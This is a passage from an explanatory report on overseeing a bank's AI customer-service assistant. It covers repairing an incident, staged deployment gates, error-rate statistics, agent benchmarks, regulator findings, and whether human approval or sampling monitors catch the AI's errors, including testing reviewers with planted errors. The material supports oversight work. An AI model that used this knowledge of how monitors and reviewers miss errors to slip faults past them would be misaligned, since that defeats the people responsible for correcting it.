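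| Customers | Age of the fee | What happened | What the bank should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 31 to 60 days | They missed a refund they were due | Pay the refund and any further losses; correct the statement |
| 40 | Up to 30 days | They received the right decision with the wrong rule | Correct the statement |
| 21 | More than 60 days | The assistant refused them correctly for the wrong reason | Correct the statement and explain why the refusal stands |

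At £30 each, the refunds come to £3,300. The bank has to date each claim from the day the customer asked. Otherwise, a customer whose fee was 58 days old on Monday would miss the real deadline because of the bank's mistake.

Interest on £30 for a week comes to a few pence, so any losses that followed from the missing money matter more. If the missing £30 caused a rent payment to fail and the landlord charged £15, the bank should pay that as well. Customers may not think to ask, so staff should check the 110 accounts for payments that failed after the refusals. Paying each customer a flat £20 for the trouble would add £2,200 and avoid arguments over small amounts.

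A person should write the correction, because the assistant is still under suspicion. It might read:

> On Tuesday our assistant told you that you had 30 days to claim back a fee. That was wrong. You have 60 days. We have paid your £30 refund into your account, plus £20 for the trouble. If our mistake cost you anything else, please call us and a member of staff will put it right.

Someone outside the repair team should then check the work against the account system rather than a spreadsheet column marked "paid". Staff will already have refunded some customers who phoned, so the checker also has to look for duplicate refunds. Some letters will come back from old addresses, and some accounts will have closed. The repair is complete only when each customer on the list has received a correction and any money due, or staff have recorded their attempts to reach that customer.

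### Conditions for restarting

The bank should write its restart conditions before any incident. For this one, it would need to:

- show what caused the false answers;
- test the fix on the conversations that failed;
- identify the customers it harmed;
- return the assistant at a lower stage than before;
- have someone other than the fixer approve the restart.

Nobody may ever learn why the updated model gives 30 days instead of 60. The bank can still establish the cause well enough to act if the false answer appears with the new model, disappears with the old one and returns with the new one. It should also investigate how the change got through. In October 2011, ten months before its collapse, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks used test data to produce live price quotes. It changed that system and extended a checklist, but didn't check whether its other systems could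 send bad orders. The SEC criticised it for preventing only "the exact problem at hand". The bank would make the same mistake if it only added "60 days" to the assistant's instructions, because it still couldn't detect the supplier's next unannounced update. Asking the assistant the same set of questions every day would be a better safeguard.

Testing the repaired version on the failed conversations can mislead staff because a language model doesn't always repeat its mistakes, even when nothing has been fixed. Staff should first rerun those conversations on the faulty version. If it gives the false answer again in 150 of 167 conversations, a run with no errors on the repaired version is good evidence that the fix works. If only 3 fail again, the fault depends mostly on chance, and a run with no errors would be much weaker evidence. The bank would then need about 600 new conversations without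 an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below the 0.5% tolerance.

Under the third condition, the bank must find the affected customers before restarting, but it can finish paying them afterwards. The search comes first because people turn their attention elsewhere once a service is running again, and because it may reveal a different fault. Completing the list first delays the restart by a week or more, which is reasonable if the fallback is handling the work adequately.

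When the assistant returns, staff should again approve its work, including both refunds and replies, because this fault was in the wording of its replies. The engineer who spent three days on the repair shouldn't sign off on the restart, because she will tend to test what she thinks she fixed. The accountable owner normally approves the restart, but if the owner led the repair, another senior person should do it. A small firm may have to borrow someone from another team.

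If the supplier still offers the old model, the bank may be able to bring it back within hours, after checking that it gives the current rules correctly. The bank can then repair the new version without making customers wait.

### Pressure to restart and repeated false stops

Every day of a halt adds to the backlog and keeps customers waiting for money, so people asking for an early restart will have a reasonable argument. The bank should first add staff or let fixed rules settle the simple cases. If that isn't enough, the accountable owner could let the assistant prepare cases for staff to decide, even before the cause is known. The owner should record which restart condition the bank hasn't met, who asked for the exception and when it ends.

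A drop in complaints about the assistant is a poor reason to restart it, because complaints will fall while it is switched off, whether or not anyone has repaired it.

Repeated false stops cause the opposite problem, because staff who have seen three needless halts will hesitate over a fourth. Before loosening the limit, the bank should check that the halts really were needless. The CUSUM chart in the earlier calculation gives a false stop about once every 59 weeks when the assistant's error rate is at the tolerated level. At that rate, the chance of three or more in a 13-week quarter is about 1 in 660. Three halts in a quarter with no apparent cause therefore suggest that the assistant's normal error rate is higher than the bank believes, that reviewers are marking correct cases as wrong, or that a fault comes and goes.

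If the investigation finds that the signal is faulty, the bank can repair it, or narrow the halt so that a false alarm affects fewer customers. It shouldn't set managers a target for fewer halts, because the easiest way to meet one is to ignore alarms. The call handler was right to halt the assistant on a 5% suspicion, even though 19 out of 20 such halts will be false alarms.

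## Designing the gates for new uses

A repaired assistant returns at a lower stage than before, so the bank needs a rule for when the assistant can move up again. It needs the same kind of rule before it gives new work to an assistant that is working well. At either gate, the bank has to judge how well the assistant's results so far predict its performance at the next stage.

### Ways to expand a workflow

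Adding customers can add risk even though the assistant itself doesn't change. The first people to use it are often comfortable with chat, and later ones may write differently or need more help. The harm from a fault also grows with volume. If the example bank doubled its refund requests to 40,000 a week, a fault that paid £50 on every request would cost about £12,000 an hour instead of £6,000, and a full fallback would need 144 people instead of 72.

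A new language affects every person and system that reads the text, even though it doesn't add rules as a new product does. If the bank adds Polish, its reviewers, complaint counts and search for affected customers all have to work in Polish. If 1% of requests were in Polish, the weekly sample of 400 would include only about four of them.

A new action makes new errors possible. Once an assistant can change customers' addresses, it could send a replacement card to the wrong house. The bank can't judge that risk from the assistant's record on refunds, even if that record is perfect.

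Raising the money limit can change the risk even if every other rule stays the same. If the limit were £500 instead of £50, the fault that pays the maximum on every request would cost about £60,000 an hour. The system would also receive more dishonest requests, because some people would lie for £500 but not for £50.

Human reviewers catch some of the assistant's errors, so the results customers see before a firm reduces human checking overstate how well the assistant will do alone.

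Each kind of expansion needs its own gate because evidence for one doesn't cover the others. Separate gates also help the bank find the cause when results get worse. If it raises the limit and adds a language in the same week, and wrong outcomes double, it won't know which change to undo. Separate gates cause delays, so the work at each gate should match the size of the change. Raising the limit from £50 to £55 might need only a new test of the permission check.

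### Hsu's three phases

Michael Hsu proposed gates for AI in banking in June 2024 as acting head of the OCC, before he led the draft standard on agent reliability. He took the idea from electronic trading, where computers first gave traders information (inputs), then helped them act faster (co-pilots), and finally placed the trades themselves (agents). *AI Tools, Weapons, and Accountability* (Hsu, 2024) argued that AI was following the same path and that weak controls become much more dangerous at each step. Before a bank opens the gate to the next phase, it should have the right controls and know who is accountable.

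Hsu wanted banks to choose the gates in advance because competition makes it very hard to see in the moment that growth should slow. Between 2002 and 2005, trading in some derivatives grew faster than large dealers could confirm the trades. Some in the industry said fear of losing business had kept firms from making fixes that would have slowed transactions.

The three phases sort systems by who takes the action, which isn't enough for the example bank. If the assistant starts preparing card disputes for staff to approve, it stays in the co-pilot phase and doesn't have to pass a gate, even though the work is new. The first phase can also be risky when the information goes to a customer. Hsu described how Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved customer that he could claim a discount after booking, which the airline's policy didn't allow. A Canadian tribunal ruled for the customer. Hsu called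 the phases conceptual and said banks might also consider whether a product faces customers.

### A ladder of six stages

A bank can divide the three phases into smaller steps and write down the conditions for entering and leaving each one. The table does this for the example bank's card disputes. All the limits are invented except the 0.5% tolerance. The upper bound is the highest error rate that is plausible given the evidence.

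| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | Limits | Grounds for moving down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tests on past cases | A list of permitted actions; past disputes with agreed answers | Test copy only | A serious error sends the assistant back for redesign |
| 2. Running unseen beside staff | No serious errors on past cases; few errors in any type of dispute | 250 disputes a week; can read accounts but not change them | Any attempt at a forbidden action |
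| 3. Staff-facing use | Estimated error rate within 0.5%; upper bound below 1% | 500 disputes a week; staff decide and may consult its drafts | A serious error, or an estimate above 0.5% |
| 4. Human approval | Four weeks of staff use within the tolerance | 500 a week, up to £100 each, until the upper bound is below 0.5% | Wrong outcomes above tolerance, or staff approving without reading |
| 5. Capped autonomy | Upper bound below 0.5% on the cases it will decide; a successful stop drill | 200 a week, up to £25 each | Any stop criterion met, or too few trained fallback staff |
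| 6. Wider autonomy | Upper bound still below 0.5% at stage 5, with customer groups checked separately | Higher limits, set in advance | As for stage 5 |

Testing the assistant on past cases is inexpensive and puts no customer at risk, but the cases may reflect old rules, and developers may have adjusted the assistant until it did well on them. Running the assistant unseen, which engineers call shadow mode, deals with both problems. Software sends the assistant a copy of each new dispute and records its decision without acting on it, while staff handle the case as usual. The bank still can't see how customers would react to the assistant's questions, because customers never receive them.

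Showing the assistant's drafts to staff tests whether the drafts help them do their work. It also makes later evidence harder to interpret, because staff who have seen a draft may agree with it too easily. The bank should therefore measure the assistant's error rate before staff start seeing its drafts.

Moving a system down a level should take much less evidence than moving it up, for the same reason that a halt should be easier to order than a restart. The bank also shouldn't open a gate just because time has passed. At 20 disputes a week, three months without incident produce about 260 cases, far too few to show that the error rate is within the tolerance.

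Most UK firms with agents are on the middle steps. Lewis Silkin reports that most deployed agents in the Bank of England and FCA survey recommended actions, while people decided whether to take them and carried them out.

### How many cases a gate needs

For a sample of n cases, the upper bound at 95% confidence is the true error rate at which a result this good would occur only 5% of the time. If the sample contains no errors, the bound p satisfies

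(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

If p is 0.5%, n is 598, so the bank needs 598 cases without an error. If it finds k errors, it calculates the error rate that would produce k or fewer errors 5% of the time, using a sum of terms from the weekly check's Poisson formula. With three errors, it needs about 1,550 cases for the same p.

A small sample makes the gate quicker but more likely to reject a good assistant. The table shows how often an assistant would pass under three plans.

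| Plan | True rate 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 cases, no errors allowed | 55% pass | 30% | 9% | 5% |
| 1,550 cases, up to 3 errors | 93% | 62% | 13% | 5% |
| 2,370 cases, up to 6 errors | 99% | 80% | 17% | 5% |

An assistant with a true rate of 0.4% is within the tolerance but will usually fail all three. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the bank would need about 29,000 cases, more than all the disputes it receives in 14 weeks. To pass gates in a reasonable time, a bank therefore needs an assistant whose true rate is well within the tolerance.

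The bank has to set the number of cases before the trial. If it keeps adding cases until the bound drops below 0.5%, a bad assistant gets many chances to pass by luck, just as repeated checks give a good assistant many chances to cause a false stop. Changing the assistant partway through also restarts the count, since the earlier cases describe a different version.

### The card-dispute trial

Suppose the example bank runs its assistant in the background for six weeks, on 250 randomly chosen card disputes a week that staff also handle. (The trial and its results are invented.) Specialists then decide all 1,500 cases without seeing the assistant's answers. At 30 minutes a case, that takes 750 hours, or between four and five full-time people for the six weeks. Reviewing only the cases where the assistant and staff disagreed would take less time, but it would miss those where both gave the same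 wrong answer.

The specialists find 6 errors in 1,500 cases, an estimated rate of 0.4%. The full gate, which would let the assistant handle all 2,000 disputes a week, requires an upper bound below 0.5%. The assistant fails because its upper bound is 0.79%. At that true rate, the bank would expect about 12 errors in 1,500 cases and would still see 6 or fewer about 5% of the time. To pass with 1,500 cases, the assistant could have made at most 2 errors.

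The project team can propose only a capped stage. The assistant would start with 500 disputes a week, each limited to £100. It would first write drafts for staff to consult, then act only with staff approval. At an error rate of 0.79%, handling the full 2,000 disputes would lead to about 16 errors a week, more than the 10 the tolerance allows. The capped stage would lead to about 4, and staff would have a chance to catch them. The cap limits how many customers the assistant can harm, but it doesn't lower the assistant's error rate.

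The team will probably look for a pattern in the errors. Suppose 5 of the 6 came from the 150 disputes about cancelled subscriptions. The other 1,350 disputes had 1 error, which gives a bound of 0.35%, so the team may ask to pass the gate for everything except subscriptions. Leaving subscriptions out of the capped stage is sensible, but the team chose that split after seeing the errors, and if it tries enough ways of dividing the cases, it will find one that passes by chance. The bank should test the idea on new disputes, and about 950 with no more than one error would be enough.

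### Why refund results don't carry over

A low error rate on refunds is weak evidence of how well the system will handle disputes, because the two kinds of case have little in common. This is true even if the bank has years of good refund results by the time it considers disputes.

The bank can settle most fee refunds from its own records, which show whether it charged the fee and what its rule was on that date. A card dispute often depends on facts the bank doesn't have, such as whether a parcel arrived. The customer and the shop may give conflicting accounts, and one of them may be lying. A mistaken fee refund costs only the bank, but deciding a dispute for the customer can take money from the shop.

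The rules differ as well. UK law generally requires a bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next working day, while the card networks set their own deadlines and evidence requirements for other disputes. On a credit card purchase, the bank can be liable along with the seller if the item cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000. An assistant that applies the fee rules perfectly could still get all of these rules wrong. Since some disputes take months, the bank may learn of an error long after it has approved the next expansion.

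Pooling the results for refunds and disputes would hide the difference in their error rates, as the overall average did with bereaved customers. If the assistant is wrong in 0.3% of 20,000 refunds and 2% of 2,000 disputes, the combined rate is 0.45%, which is within the tolerance.

The bank can still use the logging, the separate login and the staff's experience of halting the assistant from its earlier work, but it has to test the stop again with the tools for disputes.

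### Getting the same case right every time

A language model can decide a dispute correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday, so one correct run shows less than it seems to. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure called pass^k, which is the probability that an agent completes the same task correctly in all of k independent runs. If it succeeds 95% of the time on every run of every task, then

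pass^8 = 0.95^8 = 66%.

To reach 95% over eight runs, the agent would have to succeed in about 99.4% of single runs.

That formula assumes that every task is equally hard, which is rarely true. Imagine two assistants that each succeed in 95% of runs overall. The first fails 5% of the time on every kind of dispute, so its pass^8 is 66%. The second handles the same 95% of disputes correctly every time and always gets the rest wrong, so its pass^8 is 95%. The bank should prefer the second, because the bank can identify the disputes that always fail and send them to staff, whereas the first assistant's errors could occur in any dispute.

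Repeated runs can't replace new cases. Running 75 disputes eight times each produces 600 results, but it doesn't meet the 600-case requirement because it covers only 75 disputes. The bank needs 600 different disputes to estimate the error rate, and can repeat a smaller set, perhaps 50, to check for consistency.

### Scores on τ-bench

Yao and colleagues' τ-bench has grown into a family of tests with a common design. A second language model plays a customer with a hidden goal, and the agent must help while following a written policy and using tools that change a database. In 2024, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. Models have since improved greatly on the older tests. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% on a later telecoms test.

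The banking test in *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) is much harder. It has 97 tasks set at an invented financial firm with 698 policy and product documents. The agent has to find the relevant rules in those documents, and many of its tools are mentioned only there. An average task draws on about 19 documents and takes between 9 and 10 tool calls.

| Banking test | Best score on a single run | Best pass^4 |
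|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, March 2026 | 25.5% (GPT-5.2) | 13.4% (GPT-5.2) |
| Sierra's later update | 37.4% (GPT-5.5) | 20.6% (GPT-5.5) |
| Artificial Analysis, December 2026 | 51.3% (Qwen3.8 Max) | Not reported |

The second row comes from Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026). Sierra, which sells customer-service agents and developed the test, says pass^4 more than doubled from 9.3%, but 9.3% was the score of the setup with the best single-run result. Shi and colleagues had already reached 13.4% with a different search method, so the best pass^4 rose by about half. The latest figure is from Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, where Grok 4.6 scored 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 scored 50.5%. The top three scores differ by less than one task is worth. The three rows used different setups, so better models may not explain the whole rise.

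Finding the right document is only part of the problem. Even when Shi and colleagues gave the models all the necessary documents, the best score was 39.7%. Some of the failures would worry a bank considering AI agents for card disputes. In one task, the agent filed a dispute and the system reported that it was under review. The simulated customer then claimed that all her disputes had been approved and asked for the credits. Many agents went ahead without checking. In another task, the customer wanted to dispute a payment and raise her credit limit, but the bank did not allow increases while a dispute was open. Many agents handled the requests in the order she mentioned them.

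A score of about 50% may understate how often the example bank's assistant would handle cases correctly, because most fee refunds need one rule and one tool call, and the test counts a task as a failure if any part of the final database is wrong. The test can also be too lenient. *Learning on the Job* (2026) notes that the grading is fully automatic for all but one of the 97 tasks and compares the final database with the right answer. So an agent could pass after telling the customer something false if it changed the records correctly.

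The simulated customers are another limit because, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, they don't capture the slang, poor grammar or varied expertise of real people. When two annotators checked 194 conversations, they found 4 in which the simulated customer made a mistake that could have caused a good agent to fail. That is about 2%, which is acceptable for ranking models but four times the example bank's tolerance. The older tests have had faulty tasks too. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* scores models on a subset of the original 50 airline tasks to get a more reliable estimate.

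Even a perfect score on all 97 tasks wouldn't get the assistant through the bank's gate, because the upper bound on its error rate would still be about 3%. The bank can use these scores to rule out weak models before it pays for a trial. For the gate itself, it could build a private test of the same kind. The bank already has three of the four parts that *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) lists for such a test: a set of tools, a database and a written policy. The fourth is a set of tasks that describe the customer, the starting records and the expected behaviour.

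### What the FCA has learned from live testing

The FCA's AI Live Testing lets firms try AI systems in real markets with help from the regulator and Advai, a company that tests AI. The first group began in October 2025 and included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. According to the FCA (2026), eight more firms started in April 2026, including Barclays, Experian and UBS. Their uses include payments made by AI agents and explanations of credit scores. Testing was due to finish by the end of 2026, with an evaluation report in the first quarter of 2027.

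Until that report appears, the best account of the findings is the set of 20 short case studies that the FCA published on 19 October 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) explains that they create no new requirements and that they draw on supervision and other work with firms as well as AI Live Testing. So it isn't possible to say which lessons came from the live tests.

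Several of the weaknesses reported at UK firms are missing gates. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that some firms had no formal process to test, challenge and approve new uses of AI. Some had deployed tools before deciding who was responsible for them, which left no clear way to escalate problems or challenge decisions when risks emerged. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) adds that some firms hadn't adapted their monitoring as their systems changed.

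The FCA also praised one firm for testing the new wording of its complaint replies on a sample of consumers before using it. The example bank could do the same with the assistant's questions about disputes, since it can't test them while the assistant runs unseen by customers.

The FCA's criticism of firms that exclude vulnerable consumers by default complicates capped stages. Leaving these customers out protects them from early errors, but the bank then reaches the next gate with no evidence about them. The bank could reasonably let specialist staff use the assistant's drafts for these customers early on, check every case, and treat moving these customers to a later stage as a separate expansion.

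### Two firms that had to go back

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot that answered calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were rising, and that the bank was offering staff overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August, the bank reversed the cuts and apologised, saying its assessment had not adequately considered all relevant business factors.

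The bank's reversal of its staffing decision shows the danger of relying on the wrong measure at a gate, though it doesn't show that the bot gave wrong answers. A bot can answer 2,000 calls without resolving them, and some of those customers will call again. Before cutting the 45 jobs, the bank could have compared the number of calls that still reached staff over several months with the number it expected without the bot.

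Klarna, a Swedish payments company, went further with its AI assistant before it changed course. In February 2024, it said that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It reported that customers were as satisfied as they were with human agents and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that this had lowered quality. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

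Klarna's early figures were better evidence than Commonwealth Bank's single count of calls, because fewer repeat enquiries suggest that the assistant was resolving problems. But they were averages from the company's first month, which can hide poor results in the hardest cases. A gate for complaints and disputes, separate from the one for simple questions, might have revealed the problem earlier. Moving down a stage also requires staff. Klarna had to recruit them, while Commonwealth Bank reversed its decision before it had lost most of its own.

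### US banks and their customers' own agents

In October and November 2026, several US banks had to decide what to allow customers' own AI agents to do. The banks can't test these agents or run them in the background alongside staff, because other companies build them and can change them at any time. The banks can still limit what the agents do in an account, and most of these banks let them read information but not move money.

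| Bank | Decision | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Bars outside agents from acting in accounts | Read-only data through approved connections |
| Citigroup | Bars agents from logging in or making transactions | Limited read-only data |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents | Is developing connections that can't move money |
| Bank of America | Limits agents' access to deposits | Wants a person to approve money leaving an account |
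| Wells Fargo | Allows agents at the customer's own risk, from 24 November | Agent use, which the bank can limit or end |

National Law Review (2026) reports that Schwab was blocking 10 to 20 attempts a week by such agents to move clients' money. Wells Fargo's terms treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer. JPMorgan will apply a similar term from January 2027 to customers who give an agent access despite the ban. These terms determine who pays for a mistake but don't make one less likely. On the ladder, Wells Fargo has let outside agents in without any evidence about how they perform.

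The banks had commercial concerns as well as safety concerns. An economist at the investment firm Apollo warned that agents could move customers' idle cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%, while the average US checking account pays 0.1%. According to The Paypers (2026), paying 3% on their interest-free deposits would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year. A bank therefore has a commercial reason to keep this gate closed even if the agents become reliable, which makes it more important to say in advance what would open it. Bank of America has named one condition, which is that protocols establish who is liable for payments an agent authorises. JPMorgan has given no timeline for direct access.

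The FCA took a more open position in November. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the regulator asked firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent. Firms that accept them need a way to establish whether they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent is allowed to do.

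## Deciding when staff approval can end

When the example bank moves from staff approval to human monitoring, the mistakes its staff now catch will start reaching customers. No other gate changes customers' exposure as much, so the bank should first find out how many mistakes its staff are catching.

### What approval is worth

Suppose 1% of the assistant's drafts are wrong and staff catch half of them (like all the bank's figures, these are invented). Then

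wrong outcomes = share of drafts that are wrong × share of those that staff miss,

which is 1% × 50%, or 0.5%. That is 100 customers a week and exactly the tolerance. Without approval, 1% would be wrong, or 200 customers a week. The check of finished cases can't reveal this, because it measures the assistant and the staff together.

Staff can also make mistakes. If they wrongly overturn one correct draft in 1,000, about 20 more customers a week get a wrong outcome, and approval prevents a net 80 wrong outcomes rather than 100. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) suggests that this needn't be a big problem. In that experiment, bankers at a large European savings bank had the final say over AI investment advice, and the results didn't support the concern that they would override it inefficiently.

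Staff approval takes 500 hours a week at 1.5 minutes a case. At £20 an hour, it costs £10,000 a week, or £100 for each wrong outcome prevented. A wrong refund costs the bank £50 at most, so approval loses money if it only catches routine errors. It is worth more against a fault that affects every case. If reviewers each have a 50% chance of spotting a wrong refund, the chance that they miss ten in a row is about 1 in 1,000. That protection disappears if the reviewers rely on the same outdated fee document as the assistant.

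The bank can't get a reliable catch rate from its ordinary records. Suppose staff correct 100 wrong drafts in a week of 20,000 cases, and the check of 400 finished cases finds 2 errors that they missed. That suggests they missed 100 errors that week, but the sample is so small that the true number could be anywhere from 12 to about 360. The catch rate could then be anywhere from 22% to 89%.

### Planting errors

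A better method is to put drafts with known errors into the approval queue and count how many staff reject. If they catch 50 out of 100, the 95% interval is roughly

50% ± 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100),

or 40% to 60%. With 1% of drafts wrong, between 0.4% and 0.6% would reach customers, so the test can't settle whether the bank is within its tolerance. Planting 400 errors would halve the width of the interval.

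The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. Suppose 60 of the 100 are wrong dates, of which staff catch 45, and 40 are misapplied rules, of which they catch 5. Staff catch 50% overall. But if four in five of the assistant's real errors are misapplied rules, staff would catch only 25% of its real errors (0.8 × 12.5% + 0.2 × 75%), and 0.75% of customers would get a wrong outcome.

Each planted draft should use an invented customer, and the payment system should discard the refund if somebody approves it. The bank should spread the drafts over several weeks, because planting 100 in one week would raise the share of wrong drafts from 1% to 1.5%, which might make staff more alert. It should tell staff that tests happen but not which cases are tests. It shouldn't use the results to rank people, since 100 errors shared among 18 approvers is only five or six each.

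*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting errors to detect when a reviewer's judgment is slipping, rotating people between tasks, and keeping approval away from anyone who benefits from the result. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a broader measure for AI developers: the share of planted flaws that both software monitors and human reviewers miss. It says nobody has published such a test of those companies' human reviewers. A bank that ran one would have better evidence about its own reviewers than AI developers have published about theirs.

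### How well people check an AI's work

The experiment closest to refund approval comes from debt-collection cases. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students check whether court claims by debt buyers (firms that buy unpaid debts from lenders) met seven legal requirements. Students who saw an AI's recommendations, with quotations from the case files, were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those who didn't. They caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students would have avoided. The students had up to ten minutes per case, and wrong claims were far more common than one in 100, so a bank shouldn't expect the same catch rate from its approvers.

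Real reviewers often have less time. The Los Angeles court that supplied the cases gives its staff about four minutes per case. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court rejected none on the requirements studied, although Worledge and colleagues found that 6 had defects serious enough to block the judgment. The court used no AI in these reviews, so people can approve defective requests even without it. The example bank's staff have 1.5 minutes per case, though a fee refund is much simpler than a 55-page court file.

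Time pressure can also make people rely more on an AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a pathology experiment with 28 participants in which a measure of reliance on the AI's advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 when time was short, a modest effect in a small group.

#### Explanations that persuade

Having the assistant explain each decision may not help a bank's staff judge whether the decision is right. In the FCA research note *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), 8,860 UK adults judged five invented credit decisions, three of which were wrong. People who saw the data available to the algorithm judged 82% correctly. Those who saw how the algorithm had weighed the data, with or without the data itself, did 3 to 7 percentage points worse, yet more of them felt confident about challenging a wrong decision.

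The harm depended on the type of error. When the algorithm had used false data about the applicant, more than nine in ten people noticed, whichever explanation they had. When it had ignored something relevant, such as a very high income, 51% of those who saw only the data objected, compared with 31% of those who also saw the exact decision rule. The people who saw the rule may have checked only whether the algorithm had followed it, not whether it was sensible. These were consumers judging made-up cases, but an approver reading "refund refused because the 30-day limit has passed" could easily do the same.

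In Arizona State University's interview *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), the researcher Tian Lu says that loan officers in a field experiment who saw the factors behind a recommendation overrode it about as often as before, but chose better cases to override. They did well when they noticed that the factors contradicted the recommendation, but frequent disagreement made decisions worse. The interview gives no sample size.

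The two results are compatible if an explanation's usefulness depends on whether it gives the reviewer something to check. For a refund, that would be the fee on the account and the current rule, taken directly from the bank's records. A better layout alone may achieve little. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display for reviewing an agent's work. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervising a programming agent were also often confident while missing hidden defects.

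#### Does expertise protect against this?

Professional experience helps people catch AI errors, though how much is disputed. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. They worked in banking and human resources, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025), so they might plausibly do such checking at work. In a tutoring exercise, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that when the AI gave a wrong answer with no explanation, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and members of the public about 76%.

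The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of earlier experiments, is more encouraging. Nine of its studies found that people deferred too much to automated advice, and four did not. The evidence of too much deference was much weaker where experts did realistic versions of their own work. Many of the other participants were online workers with little reason to care about the answer. Bank staff do have a reason to care, unless their manager measures them only on how many cases they clear.

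#### When errors become rare

A reviewer who has approved 300 good drafts in a row will probably read the next one less carefully. Lijo (2026) argues in *Counting the Bandages* that this can be sensible. In his mathematical model, a worker who weighs the time spent checking against the harm from a missed error checks less as the AI improves. The share of errors that slip through stays the same until errors are so rare that the worker stops checking altogether.

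If the example bank's staff behaved this way, halving the assistant's errors might not help customers. The share of drafts that are wrong would fall from 1% to 0.5%, but staff would stop reading them, so the share of wrong drafts reaching customers would stay at 0.5%. If the bank multiplied the new error rate by the old catch rate, it would expect 0.25%. It therefore has to measure the catch rate again whenever the assistant improves.

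Lijo, an independent researcher, tested the idea on an AI reviewer rather than on people. When he told the reviewer that errors in the briefs were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. People may not change how much they check by as much.

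His model also gives the error rate at which checking stops paying:

break-even rate = minutes to find an error ÷ (minutes a missed error costs − minutes to repair it).

On his assumptions, staff who catch half the errors in 1.5 minutes need about 2.2 minutes on average to find one. A wrong £50 payment costs as much as 150 minutes of staff time at £20 an hour, and repairing it might take 6 minutes. Checking therefore breaks even when about 1.5% of payments are wrong, so checking payments from an assistant that is wrong 1% of the time costs more than it saves. If a wrong refusal makes a customer miss her rent and costs her £500, the break-even rate falls to about 0.15%, so refusals are well worth checking.

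### What supervisors want

Supervisors don't accept approval that is only a click, as the OCC's questions about reviewers' time and authority suggest.

Two officials at the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes rules for banks in the EU, want people to stay involved when banks use AI, according to interview remarks in The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*. Ruta Merkeviciute, the EBA's head of digital finance, says people should check the results of AI credit assessments at numerous points, not only at the end. Her colleague Alain Otaegui accepts a high degree of automation for tasks such as identity checks, but wants banks to keep "at least some minimum level of human on the loop". The EBA had reported in November 2025 that it saw no immediate need for new guidelines, according to Regulation Tomorrow.

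Checking at several points makes sense for refunds. If the fee document is wrong, staff who use it to approve refunds would miss the resulting errors, but checking the document when a rule changes can prevent them.

In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech on 30 June, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said it was "unlikely to be realistic" to depend on a person being involved in everything AI agents do, and that more sophisticated governance may be needed. She was discussing agents that trade in markets and shop for consumers, which may act far too fast or too often for anyone to approve each step. The example bank's assistant handles two requests a minute, and 18 people already approve them all. Her argument therefore doesn't show that the bank must end staff approval, though it would apply if volumes grew a hundredfold.

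### Whether monitoring can do the same job

With monitoring, one person watches many refunds and steps in only when something looks wrong. This saves money because most cases go unread. At 119 requests an hour, a single monitor has 30 seconds for each. Reading every case for 1.5 minutes would take three people at all times, as approval does now. If monitors read one case in ten and catch half the errors they see, they find 10 of the 200 wrong drafts each week, and the other 190 take effect.

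A refund takes a few seconds, so a monitor who spots an error will usually be too late to prevent it. The bank could hold each refund for two hours before paying it. If 12,000 of the week's 20,000 requests end in a refund, roughly 140 refunds would be waiting at any time, and a monitor who noticed a fault could cancel them. Customers who need the money urgently would need a way to avoid the delay.

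Whether catching an error late matters depends on what the assistant has done. If the bank notices a mistaken credit to one of its own accounts, it can usually reverse it, but it can't make a customer forget a false statement. Monitoring works best against repeated faults, which a few errors are enough to reveal, and worst against scattered errors that nobody looks for.

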